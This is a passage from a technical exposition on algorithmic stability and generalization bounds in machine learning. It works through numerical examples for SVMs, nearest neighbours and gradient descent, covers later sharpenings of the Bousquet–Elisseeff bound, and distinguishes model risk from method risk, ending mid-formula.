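The proof applies Theorem 12 to the ramp loss, with $M = 1$ and stability $\beta/\tau$. This gives an upper bound on the expected ramp loss on a new example, which also bounds the true error rate because the ramp loss is never below the 0-1 loss. The leave-one-out version replaces the training error with the leave-one-out average of the ramp loss, and $2\beta/\tau$ with $\beta/\tau$.

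The bound now starts from the average ramp loss on the training set, which can be higher than the ordinary training error. Suppose a filter gets 500 of its 10,000 training messages wrong, gets 2,000 right with $yf(x) = \tau/4$, and gets the other 7,500 right with $yf(x)$ above $\tau$. Its training error is 5%. Each of the 2,000 messages with $yf(x) = \tau/4$ has a ramp loss of 0.75, so the average ramp loss is 20%, and the theorem adds its margin to that. A smaller $\tau$ penalizes fewer correct answers but makes $\beta/\tau$ larger. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the ramp loss approaches the 0-1 loss, and the margin grows without limit.

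Smoothing the loss does not make the predicted labels more stable. Soloff, Barber and Willett (2024), in *Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax*, point out that a classifier's estimated probabilities can be extremely stable while its predicted label is not, because an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can alter which label ranks first. Their method returns both labels when the top two probabilities are close. With two labels and an inflation parameter of 0.1, "close" means a difference of less than about 7 percentage points.

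Soloff and colleagues combine this rule with averaging over models fitted to random halves of the training data. With 10,000 training examples, their method guarantees, for any algorithm and any input, that at most 50 of the examples would, if dropped individually, produce a set of labels with nothing in common with the original set. This is useful to someone who has to act on a single prediction, but it does not supply a $\beta$ for Theorem 12, which allows no exceptions.

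### A support vector machine with 10,000 examples

A soft-margin support vector machine minimizes the average of $\max(0, 1 - yf(x))$ over the training examples plus the penalty $\lambda\|f\|_k^2$. This loss has a slope of at most 1, so the argument for regularized regression gives a classification stability of $\kappa^2/(2\lambda m)$. With $\tau = 1$, Theorem 17 becomes

$$R \le R^1_{\text{emp}} + \frac{\kappa^2}{\lambda m} + \left(1 + \frac{2\kappa^2}{\lambda}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

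The table gives the margin for $\kappa = 1$, $m = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$. The corresponding one-sided Hoeffding margin for a fresh test set of 10,000 examples is 0.012.

| $\lambda$ | Margin | Lowest possible ramp loss in training | Lowest possible bound on the true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.037 | 0.5 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.061 | 0 | 0.061 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 0.01 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

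With $\lambda = 0.01$ the bound is vacuous. With $\lambda = 1$ the margin is only three times that of a fresh test set, but the bound is still useless because, as in the house-price example, $f(x)$ is at most $1/(2\lambda)$, which is 0.5 here. Even a correct answer therefore has a ramp loss of at least 0.5, so the theorem cannot guarantee that the classifier is better than a coin flip, even if it is excellent.

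Changing the ramp width does not solve this problem. Both the margin and the lowest possible ramp loss depend on $\lambda$ and $\tau$ only through their product, and the best product is 0.5. So for a support vector machine with 10,000 examples, no choice of $\lambda$ and $\tau$ can bring the bound below 6.1 percentage points, five times the margin of the fresh test set. Even reaching 6.1 points would require a ramp loss of zero on every training example. Bousquet and Elisseeff say that a stable algorithm must accept a significant number of training errors in return for a simpler function.

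The theorem also requires $\tau$ to be fixed before anybody sees the data. Theorem 18 removes this restriction and holds for all widths up to a chosen maximum at once. It multiplies $\beta$ by $e \approx 2.72$ and adds a term that grows extremely slowly as $\tau$ shrinks. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a width of 1, which is also the maximum, the margin rises from 0.061 to 0.16. (This uses $\ln(2/\delta)$, which is what the proof supports. The printed theorem has $\ln(1/\delta)$.)

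The support vector machine in these calculations omits the unpenalized constant that the usual version adds to $f(x)$. Bousquet and Elisseeff left open whether their analysis could include the constant. They also cover weighted votes of fixed classifiers with a relative-entropy penalty, for which $\beta$ is at most $M/(\lambda m)$, where $M$ is the largest loss of a single classifier. For the 0-1 loss, this bound is twice the one for the support vector machine with $\kappa = 1$.

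### Nearest neighbours

The nearest-neighbour rule gives each new input the label of the closest training example. Removing an example can reverse the labels of the inputs around it, so the uniform stability is 1. A ramp does not help much. If $f(x)$ is the average label of the $k$ closest examples, removing one example can change $f(x)$ by $2/k$. Even with $k = 1{,}000$ and 10,000 training examples, Theorem 17 with $\tau = 1$ gives a margin of 0.995.

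The average change is tiny, and the hypothesis stability of the rule is at most $k/m$, as for any $k$-local rule. For a majority vote between two labels, Devroye and Wagner improved this to $4\sqrt{k}/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,m)$, which is the smaller of the two from three neighbours upwards. Bousquet and Elisseeff's Theorem 11 turns hypothesis stability $\beta_1$ into a bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

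$$R \le R_{\text{loo}} + \sqrt{\frac{M^2 + 6Mm\beta_1}{2m\delta}}.$$

This theorem uses the 0-1 loss itself and needs no ramp, but its margin, like that of the corresponding bound for the training error, is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\delta}$. For 10,000 examples, the margins are:

| Estimate | $\delta = 0.05$ | $\delta = 0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, one neighbour | 0.084 | 0.59 |
| Leave-one-out, nine neighbours | 0.17 | 1.2 |
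| Fresh test set | 0.012 | 0.019 |

Reducing the failure probability from 0.05 to 0.001 multiplies the nearest-neighbour margins by about 7, but the test-set margin by only 1.5. The bound for one neighbour is loose but informative at 0.05 and becomes almost uninformative at 0.001.

The other half of Theorem 11, which estimates the true error from the training error, is useless for nearest neighbours with $k = 1$. Every training example is its own nearest neighbour, so the training error is 0 whatever the true error is, unless two examples share the same input. The margin depends on how much the loss on an example changes, on average, when that example is left out. Here that change equals the average leave-one-out error, which does not shrink with more data. If that error is 10%, the margin is about 3.5, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. Devroye and Wagner show that the training error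 becomes a reasonable estimate only when $k$ is large.

In the table, nine neighbours have a worse guarantee than one, although a vote of nine should be more robust to noise. Bousquet and Elisseeff found this counterintuitive and wondered whether such bounds were useful. But the effect of $k$ is at least partly real. Celisse and Mary-Huard (2015), in *Theoretical analysis of cross-validation for estimating the risk of the k-Nearest Neighbor*, give an example with two equally likely inputs, each with a fixed label, and $k$ at least half the sample size. In this example, dropping one training example changes the expected error by at least a constant times $\sqrt{k}/m$, so Devroye and Wagner's rate cannot be improved without assumptions about the data.

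An exponential bound for nearest neighbours has existed since 1979. For one neighbour and inputs in the plane, Devroye and Wagner bound the probability that the leave-one-out error misses the true error by more than $\varepsilon$ by

$$2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/18} + 6e^{-m\varepsilon^3/864}.$$

With 10,000 examples, this gives a margin of 0.75 at $\delta = 0.05$ and 0.91 at $\delta = 0.001$, both larger than the margins from Theorem 11. The exponential bound gives a smaller margin only when the failure probability is very small and the sample is very large. With a million examples and a failure probability of one in a million, its margin is 0.24, while Theorem 11 gives 1.9.

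Exponential bounds for nearest neighbours must depend to some extent on $k$, although Bousquet and Elisseeff write that they do not. Devroye and Wagner's bound multiplies the constant 864 by $k$. If all the other examples vote, the rule behaves like the majority predictor in Kearns and Ron's coin-flip example, whose true error is 50% but whose leave-one-out error is 100% whenever the two labels are equally common in the sample. With 10,000 examples, this happens about 0.8% of the time.

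## How tight the bound can be and which algorithms it covers

The margin in Theorem 12 does not shrink as $m$ grows if an algorithm's stability is only of order $1/\sqrt{m}$, as it is for regularized methods at the penalty weight that often works best. *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2019) reports the same for gradient descent. The theorem therefore gave no useful guarantee for some of the methods it was meant for when they were run at their best settings. Twenty-four years passed before anyone knew exactly how much of this limitation came from the proof.

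The later work measures stability by $\gamma$, the effect of replacing a training example, and the comparisons below use the version of Theorem 12 stated in terms of $\gamma$.

### A stability part and a sampling part

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Algorithmic Stability I*, split the generalization gap in two. Let $f_S(z)$ be the loss at $z$ of the model fitted to the sample $S$, and let $\bar f(z)$ be the average of this loss over all the samples that the algorithm might have received. Then

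$$R - R_{\text{emp}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z[(f_S - \bar f)(z)] - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m (f_S - \bar f)(z_i)}_{\text{stability part}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z[\bar f(z)] - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m \bar f(z_i)}_{\text{sampling part}}.$$

The function $\bar f$ does not depend on the sample, so the sampling part is the error in estimating a fixed model's accuracy from $m$ fresh examples. Hoeffding's inequality bounds it by $M\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2m}$. No theorem can remove this part, because it is the entire estimation error when an algorithm ignores its data.

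The stability part arises because the model is scored on the same examples it was trained on. By the exchange argument in the proof of Theorem 12, its expected value is at most $\gamma$, but the 2002 proof allows for a deviation of $\gamma\sqrt{2m\ln(1/\delta)}$. For $\delta = 0.05$, this deviation is 245 times $\gamma$ with 10,000 examples and 2,448 times $\gamma$ with a million.

The factor $\sqrt{m}$ comes from McDiarmid's inequality, which uses only the limit on how much replacing one example can change the gap. Some functions with this property do deviate that much, such as a sum of $m$ independent terms that are each $\gamma$ or $-\gamma$. But the generalization gap has more structure, which Bousquet and colleagues capture with $m$ quantities $g_1, \dots, g_m$. To define $g_i$, they replace $z_i$ with a random stand-in, refit the model, and average the new model's risk minus its loss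 on $z_i$ over the possible stand-ins. Refitting changes no loss by more than $\gamma$, so the average of $g_1, \dots, g_m$ lies within $2\gamma$ of the gap. Because the refitted model was not trained on $z_i$, each $g_i$ has mean zero over $z_i$ when the other examples are held fixed.

Any two of these quantities are almost uncorrelated. Let $g_i'$ be the value of $g_i$ after a fresh draw has replaced $z_j$, and $g_j'$ the value of $g_j$ after a fresh draw has replaced $z_i$. Then

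$$\mathbb{E}[g_i g_j] = \mathbb{E}\big[(g_i - g_i')(g_j - g_j')\big] \le 4\gamma^2.$$

The equality holds because, in each of the other three products on the right, one factor averages to zero over an example that the other factor does not involve. The inequality holds because replacing one example changes each $g$ by at most $2\gamma$. Since no $g_i$ exceeds $M$ in size, the mean square of their average is at most $4\gamma^2 + M^2/m$, and therefore

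$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(R - R_{\text{emp}})^2\big]} \le 2\gamma + \sqrt{4\gamma^2 + \frac{M^2}{m}}.$$

With 10,000 examples, $M = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the right-hand side is 0.042. It no longer contains the factor $\sqrt{m}$. Bousquet and colleagues point out that the 2002 argument would give the same bound if the fluctuations of all $m$ quantities were the same random variable.

### Repairs to the 2002 bound

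Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, were the first to prove a mean-square bound of this kind, in the form $16\gamma^2 + 2/m$ for $M = 1$. Like the margins from averaged stability conditions, the resulting margin grows like $1/\sqrt{\delta}$, so they also proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R - R_{\text{emp}} \le 8\sqrt{\Big(2\gamma + \frac{1}{m}\Big)\ln\frac{8}{\delta}}.$$

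The proof uses a tool from differential privacy, the study of how to publish results computed from personal data while limiting what they reveal about any one person. The algorithm is run on many independent samples, and a randomized rule selects a run whose gap is nearly the largest. The rule can be designed so that the choice is itself stable, which makes the expected gap of the selected run small. The largest of the many gaps is therefore usually small, so a large gap in any single run must be rare.

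For a regularized algorithm with $\gamma$ of order $1/(\lambda m)$ and a loss with a fixed maximum, this margin is of order $1/\sqrt{\lambda m}$, as Bousquet and Elisseeff had hoped in 2002.

The 2019 paper by Feldman and Vondrák contains a quicker route to $\sqrt{\gamma}$. Hold all but $k$ of the examples fixed and apply the 2002 argument to those $k$ alone. The deviation is of order $\gamma\sqrt{k} + 1/\sqrt{k}$, which is smallest at $k = 1/\gamma$, where it equals $2\sqrt{\gamma}$. For $\gamma = 0.01$, a block of 100 examples is best. The whole training error is an average over such blocks, so the bound carries over to it. By combining this step with a careful truncation of extreme values, and repeating the combination about $\log m$ times, they obtained

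$$|R - R_{\text{emp}}| \le c\left(\gamma \ln m \,\ln\frac{m}{\delta} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}\right)$$

for an unspecified constant $c$. With $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{m}$, the two parts now shrink at the same rate, apart from the logarithms. This also settled a conjecture that Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir, Srebro and Sridharan had made in 2010. For convex losses, a regularized algorithm with $\lambda = \ln m/\sqrt{m}$ has a risk within about $c\ln(m/\delta)/\sqrt{m}$ of the best possible, with high probability and not only on average.

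Bousquet and colleagues then found a much shorter proof and reduced the stability part to the order of $\gamma \ln m \ln(1/\delta)$. The proof groups the examples into pairs, then fours, then eights, until they form one block, and it bounds the extra fluctuation at each doubling. The $\ln m$ remains because the number of doublings grows with $\ln m$, reaching 20 for a million examples, and each contributes about the same amount. The proof adds these amounts with the triangle inequality, as though all of them could be at their worst together.

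### The last logarithm

In August 2026, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed the factor $\ln m$. For every $p \ge 2$,

$$\big(\mathbb{E}|R - R_{\text{emp}}|^p\big)^{1/p} \le 33p\gamma + M\sqrt{\frac{2p}{m}}.$$

Applying Markov's inequality to the $p$-th power with $p = \ln(1/\delta)$, which is allowed for $\delta$ up to about 0.135, shows that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$|R - R_{\text{emp}}| \le e\left(33\gamma\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + M\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}\right).$$

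(Their own statement covers every $\delta$ by using $\ln(e^2/\delta)$ in place of $\ln(1/\delta)$, which makes the margin somewhat larger.)

The proof splits each $g_i$ into a term that depends on $z_i$ alone and a remainder $h_i$. The terms that depend on a single example are independent, and McDiarmid's inequality handles their sum. The remainder $h_i$ averages to zero over $z_i$ and also over all the other examples together. Suppose for the moment that each example is just a fair coin flip $\varepsilon_i$, equal to 1 or −1. Then $h_i$ must have the form $\varepsilon_i q_i$, where $q_i$ depends only on the other flips, and the main step is to bound

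$$\mathbb{E}\prod_{i=1}^m (1 + \varepsilon_i a_i)$$

by a number that does not depend on $m$, where $a_i$ is a small multiple of $q_i$.

Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen rewrite this expectation as the expected number of fixed points of a random map. The map sends each string $x$ of $m$ signs to a string of $m$ signs whose $i$-th sign is positive with probability $(1 + a_i(x))/2$. The string $x$ is a fixed point if the map sends it to itself, which happens with probability $\prod_i (1 + x_i a_i(x))/2$. Adding this up over all $2^m$ strings gives exactly the expectation above. If every $a_i$ were zero, the expected number of fixed points would be one.

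In general, one random threshold for each position sets that position's sign for all strings at once. Two strings that differ only in position $i$ cannot both be fixed points, because $a_i$ ignores position $i$ and the map gives both strings the same sign there. Two strings that differ in more places are rarely both fixed, because the $a_i$ barely change between them. The proof shows that the number of fixed points $N$ satisfies $\mathbb{E}[N(N-1)] \le K\,\mathbb{E}[N]$ for a constant $K$ below 2. Since $N \le 1 + N(N-1)/2$, we get $\mathbb{E}[N] \le 2/(2-K)$, however large $m$ is.

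To go from coin flips to real examples, we draw two candidates for each place in the sample and flip a coin to choose between them. Once the candidates are fixed, everything again depends only on the coin flips.

### What the formulas give in numbers

The table shows the margins for $M = 1$ and $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{m}$. A margin of 1 or more is vacuous. The row with $\log_2 m$ uses the constants of Bousquet and colleagues, and the margin in the mean-square row comes from applying Chebyshev's inequality to the 2018 bound.

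| Bound | 10,000 examples, $\delta = 0.05$ | 1 million, $\delta = 0.05$ | 100 million, $\delta = 0.05$ | 100 million, $\delta = 10^{-6}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem 12 (2002) | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| Mean square (2018) | 0.19 | 0.019 | 0.0019 | 0.42 |
| Square root of $\gamma$ (2018) | 2.6 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| With $\log_2 m$ | 39 | 5.6 | 0.75 | 3.4 |
| Without $\log_2 m$ (2026) | 2.8 | 0.28 | 0.028 | 0.13 |

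With 10,000 examples, the 2002 and 2026 bounds are both vacuous. With a million, the 2026 bound is 0.28, while the 2002 bound is still above 2. At a failure probability of one in twenty, the mean-square bound is clearly the tightest, and its proof takes only a few lines. With a million examples, its margin is about a fifteenth of the 2026 margin. The 2026 bound is tighter only when the failure probability is very small, because it grows with $\ln(1/\delta)$ and the mean-square margin grows with $1/\sqrt{\delta}$. The bound with $\log_2 m$ is a large improvement in theory, but it needs about seven million examples to be tighter than Theorem 12.

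For very stable algorithms, the 2002 bound is still tighter than the 2026 bound. For the algorithm that predicts the average of 10,000 house prices, the 2002 bound gives a margin of \$36,800, while the 2026 bound gives about \$93,000. At $\delta = 0.05$ and with fewer than about 12,000 examples, the 2002 margin is smaller for every value of $\gamma$.

### A learner that attains the bound

The constants could still improve, but the form of the 2026 bound cannot, at least for a theorem that uses only $\gamma$ and $M$. Liu and Lu (2020) took a first step towards proving this in *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, which constructs a learner whose gap is at least $\gamma/4 + M/(32\sqrt{m})$ with probability at least $3/64$. The learner shifts its predictions slightly towards the right answers on the inputs it has seen, which are a small fraction of all possible inputs, so its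 training error is lower than its true error by about the size of that shift. This construction leaves open what happens at small failure probabilities.

One natural construction for showing that the bound is tight at small $\delta$ fails because the loss must stay between 0 and 1. Let each example carry a random sign, let $T$ be the sum of the signs in the training sample, and let the learner shift its predictions by $\gamma T$ in the direction of the sign. The gap is then $\gamma T^2/m$. Since $T^2$ reaches the order of $m\ln(1/\delta)$ with probability about $\delta$, the gap reaches the order of $\gamma\ln(1/\delta)$, which is what the upper bound allows. But the shift is then about $\gamma\sqrt{m\ln(1/\delta)}$, which for $\gamma = 1/\sqrt{m}$ is more than the range of the loss permits. Capping the shift at that limit removes the part of the gap that the argument needs.

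*The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, 2026) gets around this by using an enormous number of features. Each feature is a random sign and the correct output is always zero, so the features are useless for prediction. The learner looks for a feature that is positive in at least about five eighths of the training examples. Any one feature has a probability of roughly $e^{-m/32}$ of meeting this condition, but with enough features, the chance that at least one does can be set to any desired level. When the learner finds such a feature, it predicts a smaller value, and so has a smaller loss, wherever that feature is positive. This lowers the loss on at least about five eighths of the training examples but only half of the population, so the training error is lower than the population error.

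A feature gains influence gradually as its count approaches the threshold. Replacing one example moves each feature's influence by at most $\gamma$, and the prediction uses only the largest influences, so the learner stays $\gamma$-stable no matter how many features there are. Separate groups of features, tuned to rarer and rarer events, put all failure probabilities into one learner. For every $\delta$ down to about $e^{-cm}$, its gap is at least a constant times

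$$\min\left\{M,\; \gamma\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + M\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}\right\}$$

with probability at least $\delta$.

This learner is impractical, since it needs more than $10^{130}$ features with 10,000 training examples, and Dewasurendra calls it adversarial. But it satisfies every condition of the stability theorems, so proving a smaller margin for a particular algorithm requires information beyond $\gamma$ and $M$, such as the curvature of the loss or a limit on the number of features.

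"Optimal" here means optimal up to a constant factor, and the factor is large. In their November paper, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen construct a learner with an explicit constant, $1/256$, that works for every $m$. The corresponding constant for the stability part of the August upper bound is $33e$, about 23,000 times larger.

### Unequal examples, random algorithms and unbounded losses

The main inequality in the November 2026 paper also extends the upper bound to cover vectors as well as numbers. It therefore applies to the gradient, the direction in which training moves a model's parameters, and bounds how far the gradient computed from the training data can be from the gradient for the whole population.

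The sampling part now depends on the variance of the loss instead of its maximum. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|R - R_{\text{emp}}| \le 84\gamma\ln\frac{e^2}{\delta} + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(e^2/\delta)}{m}\,\mathrm{Var}_z\big(f_S(z)\big)} + \frac{4M\ln(e^2/\delta)}{m}.$$

This tightens the bound when a model is rarely wrong, for the same reason that Bernstein's inequality helps on a test set. With $m = 10^6$ examples, $\gamma = 1/m$, $M = 1$, a risk of 0.01 and $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is at most 0.0009. The August bound, as published, gives 0.009.

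Stability may also vary with an example's position in the sample. For example, when an algorithm takes a single pass through the data with shrinking steps, later examples have less influence. If replacing the $j$-th example changes the loss by at most $\gamma_j$, the root mean square of the $\gamma_j$ replaces $\gamma$. If $\gamma_j$ is 0.01 for one position in a hundred and 0.0001 for the rest, the root mean square is about 0.001, a tenth of the maximum.

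For algorithms that use random numbers, it is enough that replacing an example changes the loss by at most $\gamma$ in root mean square over the random numbers. The bound then limits the root mean square of the gap, but not the gap in each individual run.

All of these theorems need a largest possible loss, and the squared error of a price prediction has none if prices have no ceiling. *Stability beyond bounded differences* (Lei, Bonnerjee, Han and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed limit on the effect of one example with a random one that has finite moments. According to Dewasurendra, the probability of a large gap then has one part that falls off like a normal distribution and another that falls only like a power of the gap's size. This slow decline is to be expected, because one extreme example can dominate the average when the loss has no ceiling.

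### Gradient descent

Most large models are trained with stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly picks a random training example and moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on it. Hardt, Recht and Singer showed in *Train faster, generalize better* (2016) that this procedure is stable for smooth convex losses.

Their argument compares two runs, one on $S$ and one on a sample that differs from $S$ in a single example, with the same random picks. Suppose that the loss is convex in the parameters, that its gradient is never longer than $\sigma$, and that the steps $\eta_t$ are short enough for the smoothness of the loss. When both runs pick the same example, the step cannot move them further apart. When they pick the example in which the samples differ, which has a probability of $1/m$ at each step, the distance between them grows by at most $2\sigma\eta_t$.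 The expected distance after $T$ steps is therefore at most $(2\sigma/m)\sum_t\eta_t$, and the expected loss at any point differs by at most

$$\gamma \le \frac{2\sigma^2}{m}\sum_{t=1}^T \eta_t.$$

For $\sigma = 1$, 10,000 examples and steps of length 0.01, one pass through the data gives $\gamma \le 0.02$, and ten passes give $\gamma \le 0.2$. Longer training usually lowers the training error, but it weakens the bound on the gap between training error and true error. Hardt and colleagues proved their generalization result only on average, and Feldman and Vondrák extended it to high probability. They observe that for most stochastic variants of gradient descent, no method of analysis other than stability gives any bound on the gap.

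If the loss has kinks, as the hinge loss of a support vector machine does, two runs can drift apart even while they pick the same examples. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (2026) quotes a lower bound by Bassily and colleagues from 2020. For full gradient descent with a constant step $\eta$ and $\sigma = 1$, the distance between runs can be of order $\eta T/m + \eta\sqrt{T}$, and the second term does not shrink with more data. Getting within about $1/\sqrt{m}$ of the lowest training error requires a total step length $\eta T$ of about $\sqrt{m}$. The term $\eta\sqrt{T}$ is then below $1/\sqrt{m}$ only if $T$ is at least $m^2$, or 100 million steps for 10,000 examples.

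Computers store parameters with limited precision. The 2026 paper shows that rounding after each step can drive two runs apart, even for a smooth convex loss, if the model has more than one parameter.

Without convexity, a step that both runs share can move them further apart. If the gradient changes by at most $s$ times the distance between two parameter settings, a shared step can multiply the distance between the runs by up to $1 + \eta s$. With $\eta s = 0.01$ and 10,000 steps, the argument allows growth by a factor of about $10^{43}$. Real training runs surely do not diverge like that, but the proof does not rule it out. *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Nonconvex Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) lists the successors of the 2016 result for convex problems, which cover kinked losses, gradients of unlimited length and "clipped" gradients that the algorithm shortens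 when they get too long. For nonconvex problems, which include the training of neural networks, the paper describes the question as largely unexplored when the assumptions about the noise are weak.

### Averaging and privacy

Bagging can make any algorithm stable to some degree. One version, which *Algorithmic stability via ensembling* (2026) calls subbagging, fits a model to every possible subset of $k$ of the $m$ examples and averages the predictions. Each example belongs to a fraction $k/m$ of the subsets, so if all predictions lie between 0 and 1, replacing one example changes the average at any point by at most $k/m$. With an absolute-error loss, $\gamma$ is therefore at most $k/m$.

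The drawback is that each model is trained on only $k$ examples. With 10,000 examples and $k = 100$, $\gamma$ is at most 0.01, which puts the algorithm in the first column of the table above. With the more usual $k = m/2$, the upper limit on $\gamma$ is 0.5, which is too large for Theorem 12 to be useful. A base algorithm that memorizes its data reaches this limit. The averaging method of Soloff and colleagues uses random halves and still gives a strong guarantee, but only because the guarantee allows a few exceptional examples.

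Random forests also train each model on only some of the input features. Ma and Sun (2026), in *Feature Bagging Provides Stability*, prove that this makes the average less sensitive to the removal of a feature, and that averaging a modest number of models is nearly as stable as averaging infinitely many. Sensitivity to features is a separate property, though, so this result gives no value of $\gamma$.

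Differentially private algorithms are also stable. If an algorithm's predictions are $\epsilon$-differentially private and the loss is between 0 and 1, replacing one training example changes the expected loss at any point by at most $e^\epsilon - 1$. This bound is about 0.01 for $\epsilon = 0.01$. For $\epsilon = 1$ it is about 1.7, which is uninformative because the loss can't change by more than 1. The bound also applies to classification, because the predictions are random and the expected 0-1 loss is therefore a probability, which can change by a small amount even though the 0-1 loss itself can't.

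### Algorithms that can fit any labels

An algorithm that can always fit its training data exactly has the worst possible uniform stability. Let $x$ be an input, and let $y$ and $y'$ be labels such that predicting $y'$ when the true label is $y$ gives the maximum loss $M$. Let $S$ be a sample that contains $(x, y)$, and let $S'$ be the same sample with $(x, y')$ in its place. The model fitted to $S$ predicts $y$ at $x$, so its loss on $(x, y)$ is 0, while the model fitted to $S'$ predicts $y'$ at $x$, so its loss on $(x, y)$ is $M$. The two samples differ in one example, so $\gamma$ is at least $M$, which is its largest possible value.

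An algorithm that fits the data almost exactly does hardly better. If the loss is the absolute error and every training prediction is within $\epsilon$ of its target, the same comparison gives $\gamma \ge M - 2\epsilon$.

Large neural networks come close to this case. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio, Hardt and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, after replacing the labels with random ones. The training error still went to zero. No classifier can predict random labels better than chance, so the true error was 90%, and so was the generalization gap. The same kind of network, trained the same way on the correct labels, classifies most new images correctly.

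The same limitation applies to any bound that depends only on the training algorithm and the sample size and holds for every population. Such a bound must also hold for the population with random labels, so its margin for these networks is at least 90 percentage points. This isn't evidence that the networks generalize badly on real images. An explanation of why they do well has to involve the data. Uniform stability ignores the data by design, because it takes the worst case over all samples, including those with absurd labels.

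When a model fits every training point, as the one-nearest-neighbour rule does, its training error gives no information about its risk, but its leave-one-out error can still be informative. Bousquet and colleagues suggest extending their bound to the leave-one-out error, using a definition of stability that excludes test points in the training set. They add that proving useful stability values for realistic algorithms of this kind would take more work.

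Hardt and colleagues conjectured in 2016 that stability could explain why deep networks generalize, but as of late 2026 the theorems for uniformly stable algorithms still do not apply to a network that fits its data exactly. One result in Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen's November paper avoids this obstacle by not assuming stability. It bounds the risk of every model that minimizes the training error, for smooth losses that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared length of the gradient is at least a constant multiple of the gap between the training error and its minimum. The condition allows nonconvex losses, but applying the bound to a particular network would require verifying the condition for that network with usable constants.

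## Judging a fitted model and judging a learning method

A fresh test set still measures the accuracy of a network that fits its training data exactly, but the test score concentrates around the risk of that one model. The same algorithm would have produced a different model, with a different risk, from another training sample.

In about 71% of training samples of 20 messages, the crude spam filter from the first section learns to block messages with links, and its risk is 10%. In the rest, its risk is 18%. (Samples in which most messages without links are spam are too rare to matter.) The average risk over all training samples is therefore about $0.71 \times 0.10 + 0.29 \times 0.18$, or 12.3%, although no training sample produces a filter with that risk.

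Suppose somebody trains the filter once, gets the version with a risk of 10%, and tests it on 10,000 fresh messages. By Hoeffding's inequality, the test-set error will lie within 1.4 points of 10% at least 95% of the time. The tester can't learn from this score that 29% of training samples lead to a much worse filter. A million test messages would shrink the margin to 0.14 points, but it would still be centered on 10%, not 12.3%.

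Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, distinguish the two quantities as the risk of a model and the risk of an algorithm. In the notation used here they are

$$R(A_S) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \bar R_m(A) = \mathbb{E}_S\big[R(A_S)\big],$$

where the expectation is over training samples $S$ of size $m$ and over any random numbers the algorithm uses. We will call the second one the **method risk**. Luo and Barber point out that researchers often treat the two as interchangeable. A paper might conclude that logistic regression performs well on a problem, when the evidence is the score of one logistic regression model on held-out data.

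### How much models from one recipe differ

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned language models to reason in Greek. When accuracy did not improve, they spent several weeks treating this as a training-data problem and built five more datasets. Then they trained one configuration three times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting values of the added parameters and the order of the training examples. On the same 1,000 questions, the three models scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than any effect of data or recipe they had measured.

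Kirouane and Petrocheilos put the sampling margin for a benchmark of this size at 3.4 points. That margin describes how one model's score would vary with other questions, so it leaves out variation between training seeds. The standard deviation over their three seeds was 4.4 points. They calculate that reliably detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per variant, and that an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. Three runs are very few for estimating a standard deviation, and here most of it comes from one bad run, in which the model left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, against 10% and 3% in the other two. They suspect that training occasionally fails, rather than that scores scatter symmetrically. Either way, one run per recipe would have been misleading.

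Most other measurements show smaller variation. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can improve language models, reports standard deviations across three training seeds that are mostly one to three points but reach 5.6 on mathematics and 6.9 on code. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers ten seeds at each of five model sizes and concludes that pre-training is largely stable, with some exceptions. For smaller deep learning systems, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) found in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* that the sampling of the data, the starting values and the choice of settings all markedly affected results.

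For the largest models, repeating the training takes too much compute. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes instead using the variation in score among the last few checkpoints (saved versions) of a single run. This requires no extra training runs, but it cannot show that another seed would have led to a different result, as happened with the second of the three Greek models.

With enough computing power, anyone can average over random seeds without collecting more data. Averaging over training samples requires new data, and the theoretical limits apply to this kind of averaging.

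### What a black-box test can certify

Suppose that somebody has $N$ labelled examples in total, for both training and testing, and wants to show that the method risk at training size $m$ is below a threshold $\tau$. Luo and Barber consider **black-box tests**, which can run the algorithm any number of times on the real data, parts of it, or invented data. Such a test can inspect every fitted model and use what it finds to choose the next run, but it cannot look inside the algorithm. It then either certifies that the method risk is below $\tau$ or does not.

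The test must be valid for every algorithm and every population: if the method risk is $\tau$ or more, it may certify with probability at most $\delta$. Its power is the probability that it certifies a method that really is good enough. For a loss with a fixed maximum and infinitely many possible examples, Luo and Barber prove that

$$\text{power} \le \delta\left(\frac{R_{\max} - \bar R_m(A)}{R_{\max} - \tau}\right)^{N/m},$$

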